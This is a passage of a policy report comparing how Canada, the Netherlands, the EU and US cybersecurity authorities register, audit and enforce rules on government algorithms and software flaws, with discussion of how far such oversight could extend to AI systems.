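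Several checks apply to the answers. They are published, so a lawyer acting for refused applicants can read them and point out a false one. Privacy officials should see the assessment before it goes online, and the department has to produce evidence if anyone asks. Peer reviewers can also object, and the 2024 draft made clear that they should examine the assessment as well as the tool. But peer review starts at Level II, so a team that scores its tool too low and gets it into Level I also avoids the reviewer who might have noticed the low score. The department also chooses the reviewer, who can be a contractor it pays.

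Wrong answers can come from a lack of expertise as well as from self-interest. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments. Benoit Deshaies, who worked on the directive's third review, suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to complete them. Assessments at the immigration department improved when people from other disciplines took part.

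Even so, the score has an advantage over the American test. In the United States, one official decides whether a tool is the principal basis for a decision, and can relabel it when a deadline approaches. A Canadian official who wants a lower level has to change specific factual answers in public. That is harder to do openly, though a team that lowers the score on five answers by a point or two each may attract less attention than an agency that drops a label. Researchers could check the published assessments for signs of this. An unusual number of mitigation scores just above 80%, or risk scores just below 50%, would suggest that teams were working backwards from the level they wanted. The Secretariat listed an evaluation of the scoring as work for after the 2025 amendments.

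### Systems that the directive leaves out

The directive applies to tools that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers an older tool only if the department changes it significantly, for instance by upgrading its analysis or using it on a new group of people. Routine maintenance and most retraining don't count. A visa model from 2018 that handled applications from one country could therefore run for years without an assessment, until the department extended it to a second country. The earliest system the government has reported dates from 1994.

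The directive applies to about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute. The armed forces are exempt because they are not legally a department, although the Department of National Defence is covered. National security systems are also exempt, but the Secretariat asks departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

The directive's widest gap in coverage is tools that do not make or support a decision about a particular person. The guide excludes research, programme evaluation, drafting and chatbots that point people to government websites. By the same logic, an AI agent that maintains a department's software would be out of scope, even though it could delete records that thousands of decisions depend on. This boundary is reasonable for the directive's original purpose, because its aims come from administrative law, which is concerned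 with whether the state treated a person fairly. But a government that wanted to commit to safe AI in general would need another instrument for these systems. The Secretariat encourages departments to apply the directive to them voluntarily, and other rules on security and privacy still apply.

The Canadian directive is stricter on pilots than the US rule because it applies as soon as a pilot's output affects a real client.

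### Published assessments and counts of government tools

If departments comply, every in-scope tool has an assessment on the portal. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are supposed to be there "and some are". According to the World Privacy Forum, nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department. That department makes a great many decisions, but it would be surprising if it had nearly half of the tools that support administrative decisions, since benefits, policing, food inspection and public service hiring involve them too.

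The first broad count of government tools came from outside government, in a database that Joanna Redden of Western University built from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests, as CTV News reported in *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. In April 2024 the database listed 303 automated tools, 95% of them federal. Some sorted temporary visa applications, and others predicted the outcome of tax cases. A draft AI law then before Parliament did not cover the government's own use of AI, according to Western News (2024).

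The government published its own list, the AI Register, in November 2025. The Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) reports that it covers over 400 systems from 42 institutions. Even if all 42 are among the 97 institutions subject to the directive, the other 55 are missing. Some of those may use no AI, but readers can't confirm that from the register.

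More than six years after the directive took effect, the Secretariat was finding out about its own government's AI in much the same way as an outside researcher. According to its *Government of Canada AI Register (Minimum Viable Product)* (2025), officials compiled the register from published impact assessments, responses to access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and existing databases. Many of these are channels that Redden had used. Departments then checked the entries.

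Neither count can be compared directly with the number of assessments. The register includes early research projects and tools that support no decision about anybody, and it leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products. The directive also covers simple rule-based software, which neither list specifically targeted. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports that departments deploy 86% of the register's 409 systems internally. Internal tools may still need an assessment, since a fraud model that only investigators see can produce flags that stop somebody's payments. The remaining 14%, or about 57 systems, is therefore not an upper limit on how many need one. To calculate a compliance rate, the Secretariat would need to record whether the directive applies to each system, and Das and colleagues describe no such field.

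Das and colleagues are more critical of what each entry leaves out. The register describes what a system can do and who built it, but mostly omits the judgement staff exercise, their training and how they handle uncertain results. They argue that this makes AI look like reliable equipment, when the public might want to contest the decisions it supports. The government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* had originally promised information on how departments trained their models and identified bias, and on who was accountable. The indicator attached to that promise required only a first version built from existing data, so the government could mark the item complete in December 2025. The Secretariat planned public consultations in 2026 to improve on that version.

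### Four reviews and a rejected compliance report

The directive's regular reviews have repeatedly found problems with compliance. During the third, people told officials that the government should publish data on whether institutions were following the key measures, and that someone outside should check that departments dealt with the risks they had identified (the Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). The resulting 2023 amendments did not create an outside check, but they extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening. They also required departments to publish their assessments and peer reviews before launch, when a warning could still affect the decision to go ahead.

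The Secretariat tried again in its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), whose first stated goal was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". Before a department launched a tool, its assistant deputy minister would have to approve a summary of how the tool met the directive and submit it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would publish an annual digest, and Canada's Chief Information Officer, who works there, would monitor implementation.

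The Secretariat adopted almost none of these proposals, and its *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025) explains why. The Secretariat's own officials objected that the Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance, because the government's compliance framework makes the head of each department responsible for it. Some of those consulted doubted that publishing a digest would improve compliance, and others worried about the workload. Almost everyone agreed that accountability needed strengthening. The Secretariat dropped the signed summaries and the digest, and instead promised guidance on reporting and a revised reporting clause. It deferred the request for an independent oversight body to a later, broader update.

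The objection about workload is not very persuasive, because a team that has completed 106 questions, a peer review and a bias test could write a summary in an afternoon. The objection about legal power is more serious, though ministers could presumably change the framework, which is their own policy. The Secretariat's page on the questionnaire, dated May 2026, also still describes the Chief Information Officer's office as responsible for "overseeing departmental compliance" with the directive. In practice this probably means answering questions and helping departments publish, so a department that never gets in touch may go unnoticed.

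Other changes went through more easily. The Secretariat added a requirement that refers to human rights law, and training on privacy, fairness and human rights for staff who work with Level III and IV tools. It gave teams space to explain some of their yes-or-no answers, which should make a doubtful score easier to challenge. Senior officials must now approve an assessment when a department updates it. Some people thought a proposed list of unacceptable uses, such as inferring people's emotions to judge the risk they pose, was too narrow, while others thought it was too broad. The Secretariat went back to align it with the European Union's list of prohibited uses.

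### What happens to a department that ignores it

The Treasury Board has strong powers on paper. The 2023 version of the directive allows it to respond to a breach with any measure permitted by the Financial Administration Act, the law on federal spending. That version also refers to a framework of consequences for institutions and individual officials. The 2024 draft deleted this section only because the broader policy above the directive already contained the same powers.

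It is unclear whether ministers have ever penalized a department or official for not complying with the directive. The Secretariat's account of the fourth review discusses compliance at length but mentions no penalties. Any penalties may have been private, but then they would have done little to warn other departments. The Treasury Board also has a say over departments' spending, but the directive does not make funding conditional on an assessment.

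Outsiders have few ways to enforce the directive. Mabkhout notes in *Directive* that Canadian government directives guide officials' discretion but are not truly binding in law. An applicant refused a visa without explanation might win in court because the decision was unfair under administrative law, and could cite the directive as a sign of what fairness requires. A missing impact assessment would probably not be enough by itself. The Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, could examine how departments apply the directive, although the directive gives no auditor a standing duty to do so. The offices of the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner are exempt from the directive to protect their independence.

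A department that cannot meet a requirement can also formally ask to be excused. It has to write down why, get approval from the responsible assistant deputy minister and its own chief information officer, and send the request to a government-wide technology board. This takes much more work and draws more scrutiny than quietly leaving the questionnaire blank.

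## Netherlands: an algorithm register checked by the national auditor

The Dutch national auditor tests individual government algorithms every year and publishes the results. Its interest in algorithms comes partly from public concern after the childcare benefits scandal. Canada's directive gives no auditor a standing duty to check whether departments follow it.

For years the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority accused parents of fraud over small errors in their childcare claims and demanded that they repay the whole benefit. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. DutchNews (2024) reports that thousands of people were wrongly accused and that algorithms were central to selecting them.

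The office began using its risk-scoring model in April 2013 to choose which benefit applications an official should check by hand. When few staff were available, they checked only the applications with the highest scores. The model used nationality as an input. In 2020 the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this unlawful and discriminatory, according to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) by the national auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The office stopped using the model in July 2020.

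Privacy law already covered what the office was doing, yet the office ran the model for seven years. It had produced a data protection impact assessment, but the assessment did not properly describe the risks or the measures against them. A new set of AI principles would probably have changed little.

Harsh repayment rules also contributed to the harm, and consultants later found messages inside the tax authority in which staff judged the risk of fraud by nationality and appearance. The model would have been easy to call harmless because it only chose whom to check. Under the current American test, an agency could have argued that the score was not the principal basis for any decision.

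### A register that no law requires

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in early 2022, partly because parliament had asked for one. The interior ministry counted 1,000 entries in September 2025, up from 675 in January (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). That is eight times as many as the British repository held seven months later, but Dutch municipalities also contribute entries, so the total is a poor measure of how well the ministries are doing.

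Under government policy, the register should include two kinds of entry, which the health ministry (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport) lists as category A, high-risk AI, and category B, other "impactful" algorithms. The ministries promised parliament that they would register their category A systems by the end of 2025. By September, only some had given a schedule for category B.

Each organisation decides which of its systems belong in these categories. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the prime minister's ministry, reviewed its algorithms in 2024, concluded that one was impactful, registered it and considered the work complete. That may be right for a small ministry, but the register does not list the algorithms the ministry examined and left out. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the justice ministry, has far more to register. Since 2023 a project group there has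 helped its organisations find their algorithms, describe them in plain Dutch and publish the descriptions in batches twice a year.

No statute requires departments to register their algorithms. *Netherlands* (2026), a law journal article, notes that no Dutch act defines an automated administrative decision, although many policy documents do. In January 2025 MPs asked the government to consider making registration a legal duty. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, replied in September that it was too soon. He preferred to develop the government's guidance on algorithms into a standard that auditors could test against. He also asked the government's internal audit service to check the register's quality and completeness.

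Since 2023, a directorate of the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI that threaten fundamental rights. The authority is not in charge of other regulators, and its power to issue orders and fines comes from privacy law, which applies only where a system uses personal data. It reports that the organisations most open about their AI are often in the public sector, and that smaller organisations lag because they have few staff to spare. It has asked the new cabinet to invest in the register and in supervisors' capacity.

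### Nine algorithms tested

The Netherlands Court of Audit is independent of the ministers whose work it examines. Its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) mentions the Court's "unique and special powers to audit". In 2021 the Court developed a framework for judging algorithms, after consulting many government organisations. The framework groups the risks of algorithms under governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four.

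*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes how auditors read an organisation's documents, interview its staff and rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite the controls. An ineffective control normally means high risk, but the context or another safeguard can justify a lower rating. In the 2022 study, an algorithm failed if it had a high residual risk on one important element.

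The Court chose nine algorithms that were in use, affected many people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. Three passed.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence office | Helps to judge whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange body | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Passed |
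| Benefits office | Assesses claims for rent benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for pandemic business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Assesses state pension claims | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Identity data agency | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points, including no privacy assessment |
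| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points, including no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points, including weak control of outsourced work |

*The nine algorithms in the Court's 2022 test.*

The identity data agency had outsourced the development and running of its photo checker under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features of a photo the software considered, so it could not tell whether the software still worked as intended or whether it rejected people of some nationalities more often. Without this information, an agency could fill in a register entry honestly and still leave out the main problem.

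Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and some lacked the expertise to do so. Many also assumed that an algorithm was working because it produced no error messages, but an algorithm can drop someone's record without reporting an error. Comparing inputs with outputs is a better test, but the organisations did not always do this.

An algorithm could fail the test without evidence that it had harmed anyone. For example, the benefits office could not adequately show that only the right staff had access to the rent benefit algorithm and its data. The stakes are still high, because the office's automated rules calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Court based its criteria on existing law and standards, including an international security standard and the government's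 own security rules, so the failures were mostly of requirements that already existed.

The Court picked risky cases, so its results don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The sample also provides little evidence about advanced AI. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, and both of the complex ones failed.

All six algorithms that failed stayed in use. The state secretary at the time asked the ministries' own chief information officers and privacy officers whether continuing to use them was responsible, and their answers satisfied her. Some organisations disputed the findings. The Court called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying, and suggested that their ministers ask both organisations to deal with the risks.

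The Court did not argue for switching off all algorithms. It noted that the benefits office needed more people to check applications without its old risk model. The health minister had also halted a promising pilot that flagged possible misuse of personal care budgets, because a national version needed a change in the law. Two years later the government had not decided whether to propose that change, and the bodies that pay out the budgets were not getting those warnings.

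### Counting 433 systems

In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national auditor, surveyed 70 government organisations about their AI, and all of them replied. Its *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. The police had the most in use, with 23.

The register listed 22 of the 433 systems (5%). This figure understates its coverage, because the total includes experiments, discontinued systems and tools that did not need an entry. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

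The Court also asked whether organisations had documented an assessment of each system's risks. They had for 132 (46%) of the 287 systems in use or on trial, had not for 81, and did not know for 74. Some said it was too early to assess an experiment, which is reasonable if they do so before launch. The gap is harder to excuse for the 30 systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk, about a third of which had no assessment. Organisations also did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use performed as expected, sometimes because they had never set a goal.

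Some organisations assessed AI risks with a full human rights assessment, others with a privacy review, a short checklist or even a business case. The government had no common instrument for this, and several organisations had written their own.

The organisations supplied all of these figures themselves, and the Court did not check them. But asking everyone the same questions exposed inconsistencies that no single organisation would have noticed. Three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one rated it minimal risk, another limited and the third high. They may have used it for different purposes, which can change the category. Organisations also have an incentive to choose a low category, because the heavier duties in EU law apply only to high-risk systems. Ewout Irrgang of the Court told the broadcaster NOS that there was a drive not to classify systems as risky, DutchNews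 reported.

Organisations can also use AI without realising it. They had bought 83 of the 287 systems from outside suppliers, and one told the Court that there was now a real chance of unknowingly acquiring AI as part of ordinary software.

Some organisations had stopped using AI systems, 141 in total, of which 121 were experiments and 20 had been in regular use. The reasons included weak predictions, negative legal advice and a lack of staff. The organisations reported that 82 of the 141 had worked as well as expected or better. The number of discontinued systems is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the reasons are also given.

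### The police, four years later

The Court has continued to test algorithms, at a rate of three a year according to a February letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). In May 2026 it published a test of iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number plate cameras for patterns of criminal behaviour. On main roads, a match with one of its profiles produces a "hit", and officers decide whether to check the vehicle. They cannot use their police powers on the basis of a hit alone.

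*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, by the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit), covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or in part. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile can run for more than a year. These safeguards are real, but the police had never done the legally required privacy assessment for iTrechter. In 2022, the Court had also found no privacy assessment for the crime prediction system.

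The team that the Court studied did not track how many of its hits officers had followed up, or how many of those checks had found anything, so the police could not know how many drivers had been stopped for nothing. The software was also so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

Parliament then questioned the Court, which replied in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. This occurs when a neutral-looking profile catches one group more often than others. For about half of the profiles the Court examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data.

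### Why the auditor cannot order a change

An outside auditor can ask for the document behind an answer and find that it doesn't exist. It can also discover things the organisation doesn't know, such as the contents of a supplier's model or the results of its own hits. Staff who fill in a register have little reason to look for either. But the Court tests very few systems. At three a year, it would need 40 years to test the 120 AI systems in use in 2024, and some of the algorithms it tests are not AI.

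The Court reports to parliament and cannot make a minister switch off a system. If it gave orders, it would later have to audit the results of its own decisions, and voters could not remove it for a bad one. Ministers answer to parliament, so parliament has to press them. When MPs asked how to get a better view of IT security at the justice ministry, the Court recommended that the minister keep tackling the causes and said it was up to parliament to question the minister about progress.

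Repeated audits do create some pressure, because the Court rates serious management problems and returns to them each year. It rated the recording of criminal judgments under the wrong name as a serious shortcoming at the justice ministry until 2026, when it lowered the rating to an ordinary shortcoming after the minister had made large improvements. The same audit found that the ministry's backlog in approving the security of its IT systems had not shrunk. By July 2025 the ministry had approved only 12% of the systems it considered high-risk, which it blamed on a shortage of staff. External audit seems to work best when a minister is willing to act on it and has the staff to do so.

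### Duties and fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies to public bodies as well as companies. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness. A public body must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the Act requires such systems to be registered.

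A Dutch minister cannot waive these duties the way a US chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and a new Dutch government cannot repeal them on its own. The Act does not cover AI for military or national security purposes.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, generally whoever developed the system. Dutch organisations had built 115 of their 287 live or experimental systems entirely by themselves, and rated 17 of those as high-risk. For these 17, they must meet the provider's duties as well as the user's.

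The AI Act lets each member state decide how far public bodies can be fined. EU privacy law does the same, and the Netherlands chose to allow such fines under that law. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the benefits office's use of nationality. The Dutch choice under the AI Act is separate. A fine on a ministry moves public money within the state, so most of its force probably comes from the publicity.

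The bans have applied since February 2025. Shortly before then, some organisations told the Court they weren't sure whether they were using a prohibited system. The Act as adopted requires new high-risk systems in areas such as benefits to comply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this by up to 16 months, so the original date may no longer apply.

Under the original timetable, public bodies have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems they were already using, provided nobody changes those systems significantly. The benefits office could have kept using its 2013 model until then without meeting those requirements, although it would still have been breaking privacy law.

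## United States cybersecurity: binding directives to agencies

The Dutch auditor can show that a police system lacks a privacy assessment, but it can't order the police to write one. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), can order nearly every civilian department to repair its software by a given date. These orders are called binding operational directives. DHS was already using them in 2015, so they are the closest tested precedent for a central body that makes other agencies carry out a technical fix.

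### The power to order a repair

The U.S. Code makes the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with OMB's director, responsible for "developing and overseeing the implementation of binding operational directives". The directives must carry out OMB's security policies, so DHS can't use them to pursue its own goals, but it can decide what agencies must do and by when. Another section of the same law requires agencies to comply, according to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the current directive on software flaws. Congress therefore both authorized the directives and required agencies to follow them, whereas OMB's order to stop using non-compliant AI depends on a catch-all clause.

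Binding directives cover civilian systems in the executive branch, including those that a company runs on an agency's behalf. They do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence agency systems. They also do not apply to Congress, the courts, state governments or private firms.

Binding directives don't necessarily carry penalties. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that Directive 22-01, the best known of them, had none for agencies that missed its deadlines. CISA could report a slow department to the White House, but the directive did not let it fine the department or disconnect its servers.

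### Directive 22-01: a public list with deadlines

Software has far more known flaws than anyone can fix. When CISA wrote its guidance on *BOD 22-01*, the national database held more than 160,000, each with a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of them. The directive, issued in 2021, required agencies to repair the exploited flaws first and created a public catalogue of them. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the supplier.

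Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten either deadline in an emergency. By CISA's own figures, attackers use half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, so the two-week deadline was presumably a compromise with what IT staff could manage.

Agencies had to report progress through a federal dashboard, which collects data from monitoring tools on their networks and automatically marks listed flaws. From October 2022, agencies not yet connected to it had to file an update every two weeks. CISA also scans agencies' systems from the internet, so it does not rely only on what they report.

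CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't apply the fix in time must take the machine off its network or isolate it. But CISA also invites agencies that are struggling to contact it about an "estimated remediation timeframe", which sounds much like an informal extension. By CISA's own account, machines that can't be updated are usually old and have to run almost without interruption, so the machines most likely to need disconnecting or isolating are also the hardest to disconnect or isolate. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) found that a substantial part of the catalogue is relevant to industrial control systems, where this problem is common.

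### Three days, with fewer staff

In June 2026 CISA replaced both directive 22-01 and an older directive on internet-facing systems with a new one (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The new directive keeps the catalogue but sorts flaws by whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain total control.

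Agencies must fix a flaw with three or more of these attributes within three days. They have 14 or 60 days to fix some of the others and can leave the rest until the next major upgrade. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that only 1% of agencies' flaws fell into the three-day group and that more than 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

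CISA said it made the change partly because attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a fix and an attack. The shorter deadline followed severe cuts to civilian agencies' budgets and staff. Butera was confident that agencies could meet it and said this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours. Lawyers at the firm Wiley were less sure, and *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the timelines.

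CISA may gain influence over suppliers, although its legal power did not change. The directive requires agencies to review their contracts, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date.

### One repair, from listing to confirmation

In October 2026 researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. On 21 October CISA, which had not yet seen an attack, urged everyone to install one of four corrected versions (8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 or 8.2.35), as gHale (2026) reported in *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*.

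On the evening of Monday 26 October, CISA added the flaws to the catalogue and gave civilian agencies until Thursday. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that companies had seen thousands of failed attempts but no confirmed success. The failed attempts were enough for CISA to list the flaws, because it counts an attempt as exploitation.

Each agency then had to find every machine running PHP and either install a corrected version or take the machine offline. Confirming the fix is simple for a machine on the dashboard, because a monitoring tool reports the version number and the flaw disappears from the list of open items. CISA may also be able to check a server on the public internet from outside. For a website that a commercial host runs, the agency has to ask the host and pass on the answer.

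The weak point is the agency's list of its machines. If an agency has 200 servers running PHP but its tools have recorded only 190, it can repair those 190 and the dashboard will show that it has finished. CISA's outside scan might find some of the other ten if they face the internet, but it can't detect flaws that are only visible from inside the network. GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) examined three agencies that used the monitoring tools and found missing information and duplicates in their hardware inventories. At one of them, about 40% of the hardware had at least two identifiers.

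A server running the correct software version can still be unsafe, because the update doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. The new directive therefore requires agencies to check for earlier break-ins in the most serious cases.

Outsiders could not tell how well agencies did, and it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. Across the internet, the scanning company Censys counted more than 10 million repaired PHP services out of 42 million by 27 October, or about a quarter in six days.

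### Did the directives make agencies faster?

The best public evidence concerns a 2015 directive that gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws DHS found by scanning their internet-facing systems. In a 2020 audit, GAO reported that DHS-validated compliance reached 87% by 2017, which was probably a peak. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the audit, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws on time, or 69%. MeriTalk reports that performance then fell by more than 20% in a year, which DHS officials attributed to a 35-day partial government shutdown.

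DHS's budget papers for 2020 give a lower figure, with agencies meeting the deadlines about half the time when high-severity flaws are counted along with critical ones, as MeriTalk reported. DHS responded in April 2019 by cutting the deadline for critical flaws from 30 days to 15. Another directive gave agencies 45 days to update certain devices, but only half of them had done so within six months. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rest of the work took two years because agencies had to replace obsolete equipment and change default settings. GAO also found that DHS verified agencies' work under some directives but accepted their own reports under others.

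Verizon's annual report on data breaches, cited in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), found that other organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, while the workload grew by 78%.

Comparing 69% within 30 days with 26% over a year makes the directive look extremely effective. There are several reasons to distrust the comparison:

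- The federal figure covers only flaws that a scanner could see from the internet, and DHS told the agencies about each one. Verizon's figure includes machines deep inside a network.
- Verizon counts full repairs, so an organisation that has updated 99 laptops out of 100 has presumably not finished.
- The federal figures are from before 2020, when there was less to repair.

Some of the repairs would have happened without an order. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) describes scans of 129 organisations, some of which were then emailed a report of their flaws. Eight months later, the organisations that received a report had fixed 52% of the serious findings, and the others had fixed 54%. Only 79 findings could be rechecked, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that ordinary maintenance fixes around half of serious flaws and that a warning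 without authority or follow-up adds little. Any estimate of a directive's effect should subtract the repairs that would have happened anyway, though their rate will differ between French shipping and American government.

Comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones has a similar problem. The catalogue only includes flaws that have a remedy and that somebody has tried to exploit. Flaws like that get headlines and urgent emails from suppliers, and IT staff would hurry to fix them even without CISA. An agency that installed the update before CISA listed the flaw also meets the deadline, although the directive had no effect.

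A fairer test would track the same flaw from the outside on the servers of civilian agencies and of bodies that CISA can't command, such as courts and state governments, and check whether the gap between the two groups widens after CISA lists the flaw. CISA could run an even better test with its dashboard data. Directive 22-01 required it to send an annual status report to the heads of DHS and OMB and to the National Cyber Director, but did not require it to publish the report.

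A directive with outside checks probably speeds up simple repairs, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to support a precise estimate.

### The annual reports that came before

The government relied on annual reporting before it had binding directives. Under the older security law, OMB oversaw agencies by setting policies and standards, and required protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" (U.S. Code's *44 USC 3543*). The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 added binding directives and kept the yearly independent evaluation of each agency.

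Annual reporting of this kind leaves plenty of room for symbolic compliance. Suppose the benefits department completes a security plan for its claims website in January, and a senior official signs the approval to operate it. In March somebody discovers a flaw in the site's software. In the autumn the department reports that the site has a plan, a valid approval and a procedure for installing updates. All three statements are true, but the flaw has been open for six months. An evaluator would struggle to show that the department's security was not "commensurate with the risk", but could easily check whether it had followed an order to "install version 8.3.36 by Thursday".

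DHS itself had trouble with approvals and with fixing critical flaws in its own components. Its inspector general recommended that the department's chief information officer enforce the rules on both. DHS agreed and pointed to monthly meetings between its chief information officer and those of the components, HSToday reported. These meetings were closer to consultation among peers than to the binding orders DHS can give other agencies.

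An agency can also meet every deadline in the catalogue and remain insecure. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) estimated that the December 2022 catalogue covered only 5.9% of exploited flaws. Fixing every flaw for which Metasploit, a public hacking toolkit, had a module would have covered 14.9%, for roughly twice the work. The catalogue has grown since, and agencies still have other security duties. The directive works better than annual reviews mainly because it requires much less. The reviews can cover things no catalogue contains, such as staff training or who has access to which files.

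### A fix that a scanner can check

It is unclear whether a central body could treat unsafe AI in the same way. It would, for example, have to define a catalogue entry like CISA's for the benefits department's fraud model, whose flags investigators confirm only three times in ten.

| What the system needs | PHP flaws | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the problem | Two CVE numbers, the same in every agency | Too many wrong flags, in one department |
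| Evidence of harm | Thousands of attempted attacks, seen by many companies | Investigators' results, and appeals from claimants who know how to appeal |
| A known remedy | Install one of four versions | Retrain the model, raise the threshold or stop using it |
| A check on the remedy | A tool reads the version number | Staff investigate a sample of claims and compare the results |
| A fallback | Take the server offline | Switch off the model and read claims by hand |

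*The same steps for a software flaw and an AI problem.*

The fraud model would not meet CISA's entry conditions. Retraining it might reduce wrong flags for one group and increase them for another, and a good result on last month's claims might not hold next month. The same model could be acceptable in a department that uses it to send reminder letters and dangerous in one that uses it to stop payments, whereas a flawed version of PHP needs replacing in both. I think this is the strongest objection to the analogy, because CISA's success depends heavily on agreeing in advance what counts as fixed.

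Directive 22-01 required agencies to disconnect a machine when they had no remedy for it, and this fallback is more promising for AI. Checking that a model is switched off is much easier than checking that it is safe. An earlier directive required agencies to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, so the power already covers removing a named product as well as updating it. A government could presumably order agencies to stop using a particular version of an AI model in the same way. It would need a good reason, and departments that depended on the model would resist the order much more than they resist an update.

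Some AI safeguards are also settings that a tool could read, such as whether an AI agent can reach the internet or whether the system keeps logs. A central body might enforce these because it can check them, and neglect the mistaken flags that cost people their rent. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust made a related criticism, that the 2026 directive ranks flaws without accounting for what an intruder could reach from the affected machine. For an AI agent, the accounts and data it can reach are a large part of the risk.

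Sistany points out that a duty that begins when an agency finds a flaw normally gives the agency a reason not to look, even where the remedy is clear. Under the new directive, the time limit for fixing a flaw starts when CISA lists it or when the agency records it on its own machine, whichever comes first. This can work because the monitoring tools send data to the dashboard regardless of what the agency would like to find, so if an agency looks less, the dashboard shows that its data is missing. CISA required the monitoring before it attached the deadlines.

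AI has no such record yet. Agencies write their own inventories and run their own tests, so requiring a department to act within three days of finding a model unsafe would mostly benefit departments that never tested their models.

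## United States defence: AI principles outside the civilian rules

CISA can't order repairs to national security systems, and OMB's AI safeguards don't cover them. US law defines these systems by what they do. They include systems used for intelligence work, commanding troops or operating weapons, and systems that hold classified information. Ordinary payroll and logistics software doesn't count, even in the Defense Department.

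### What the civilian rules leave out

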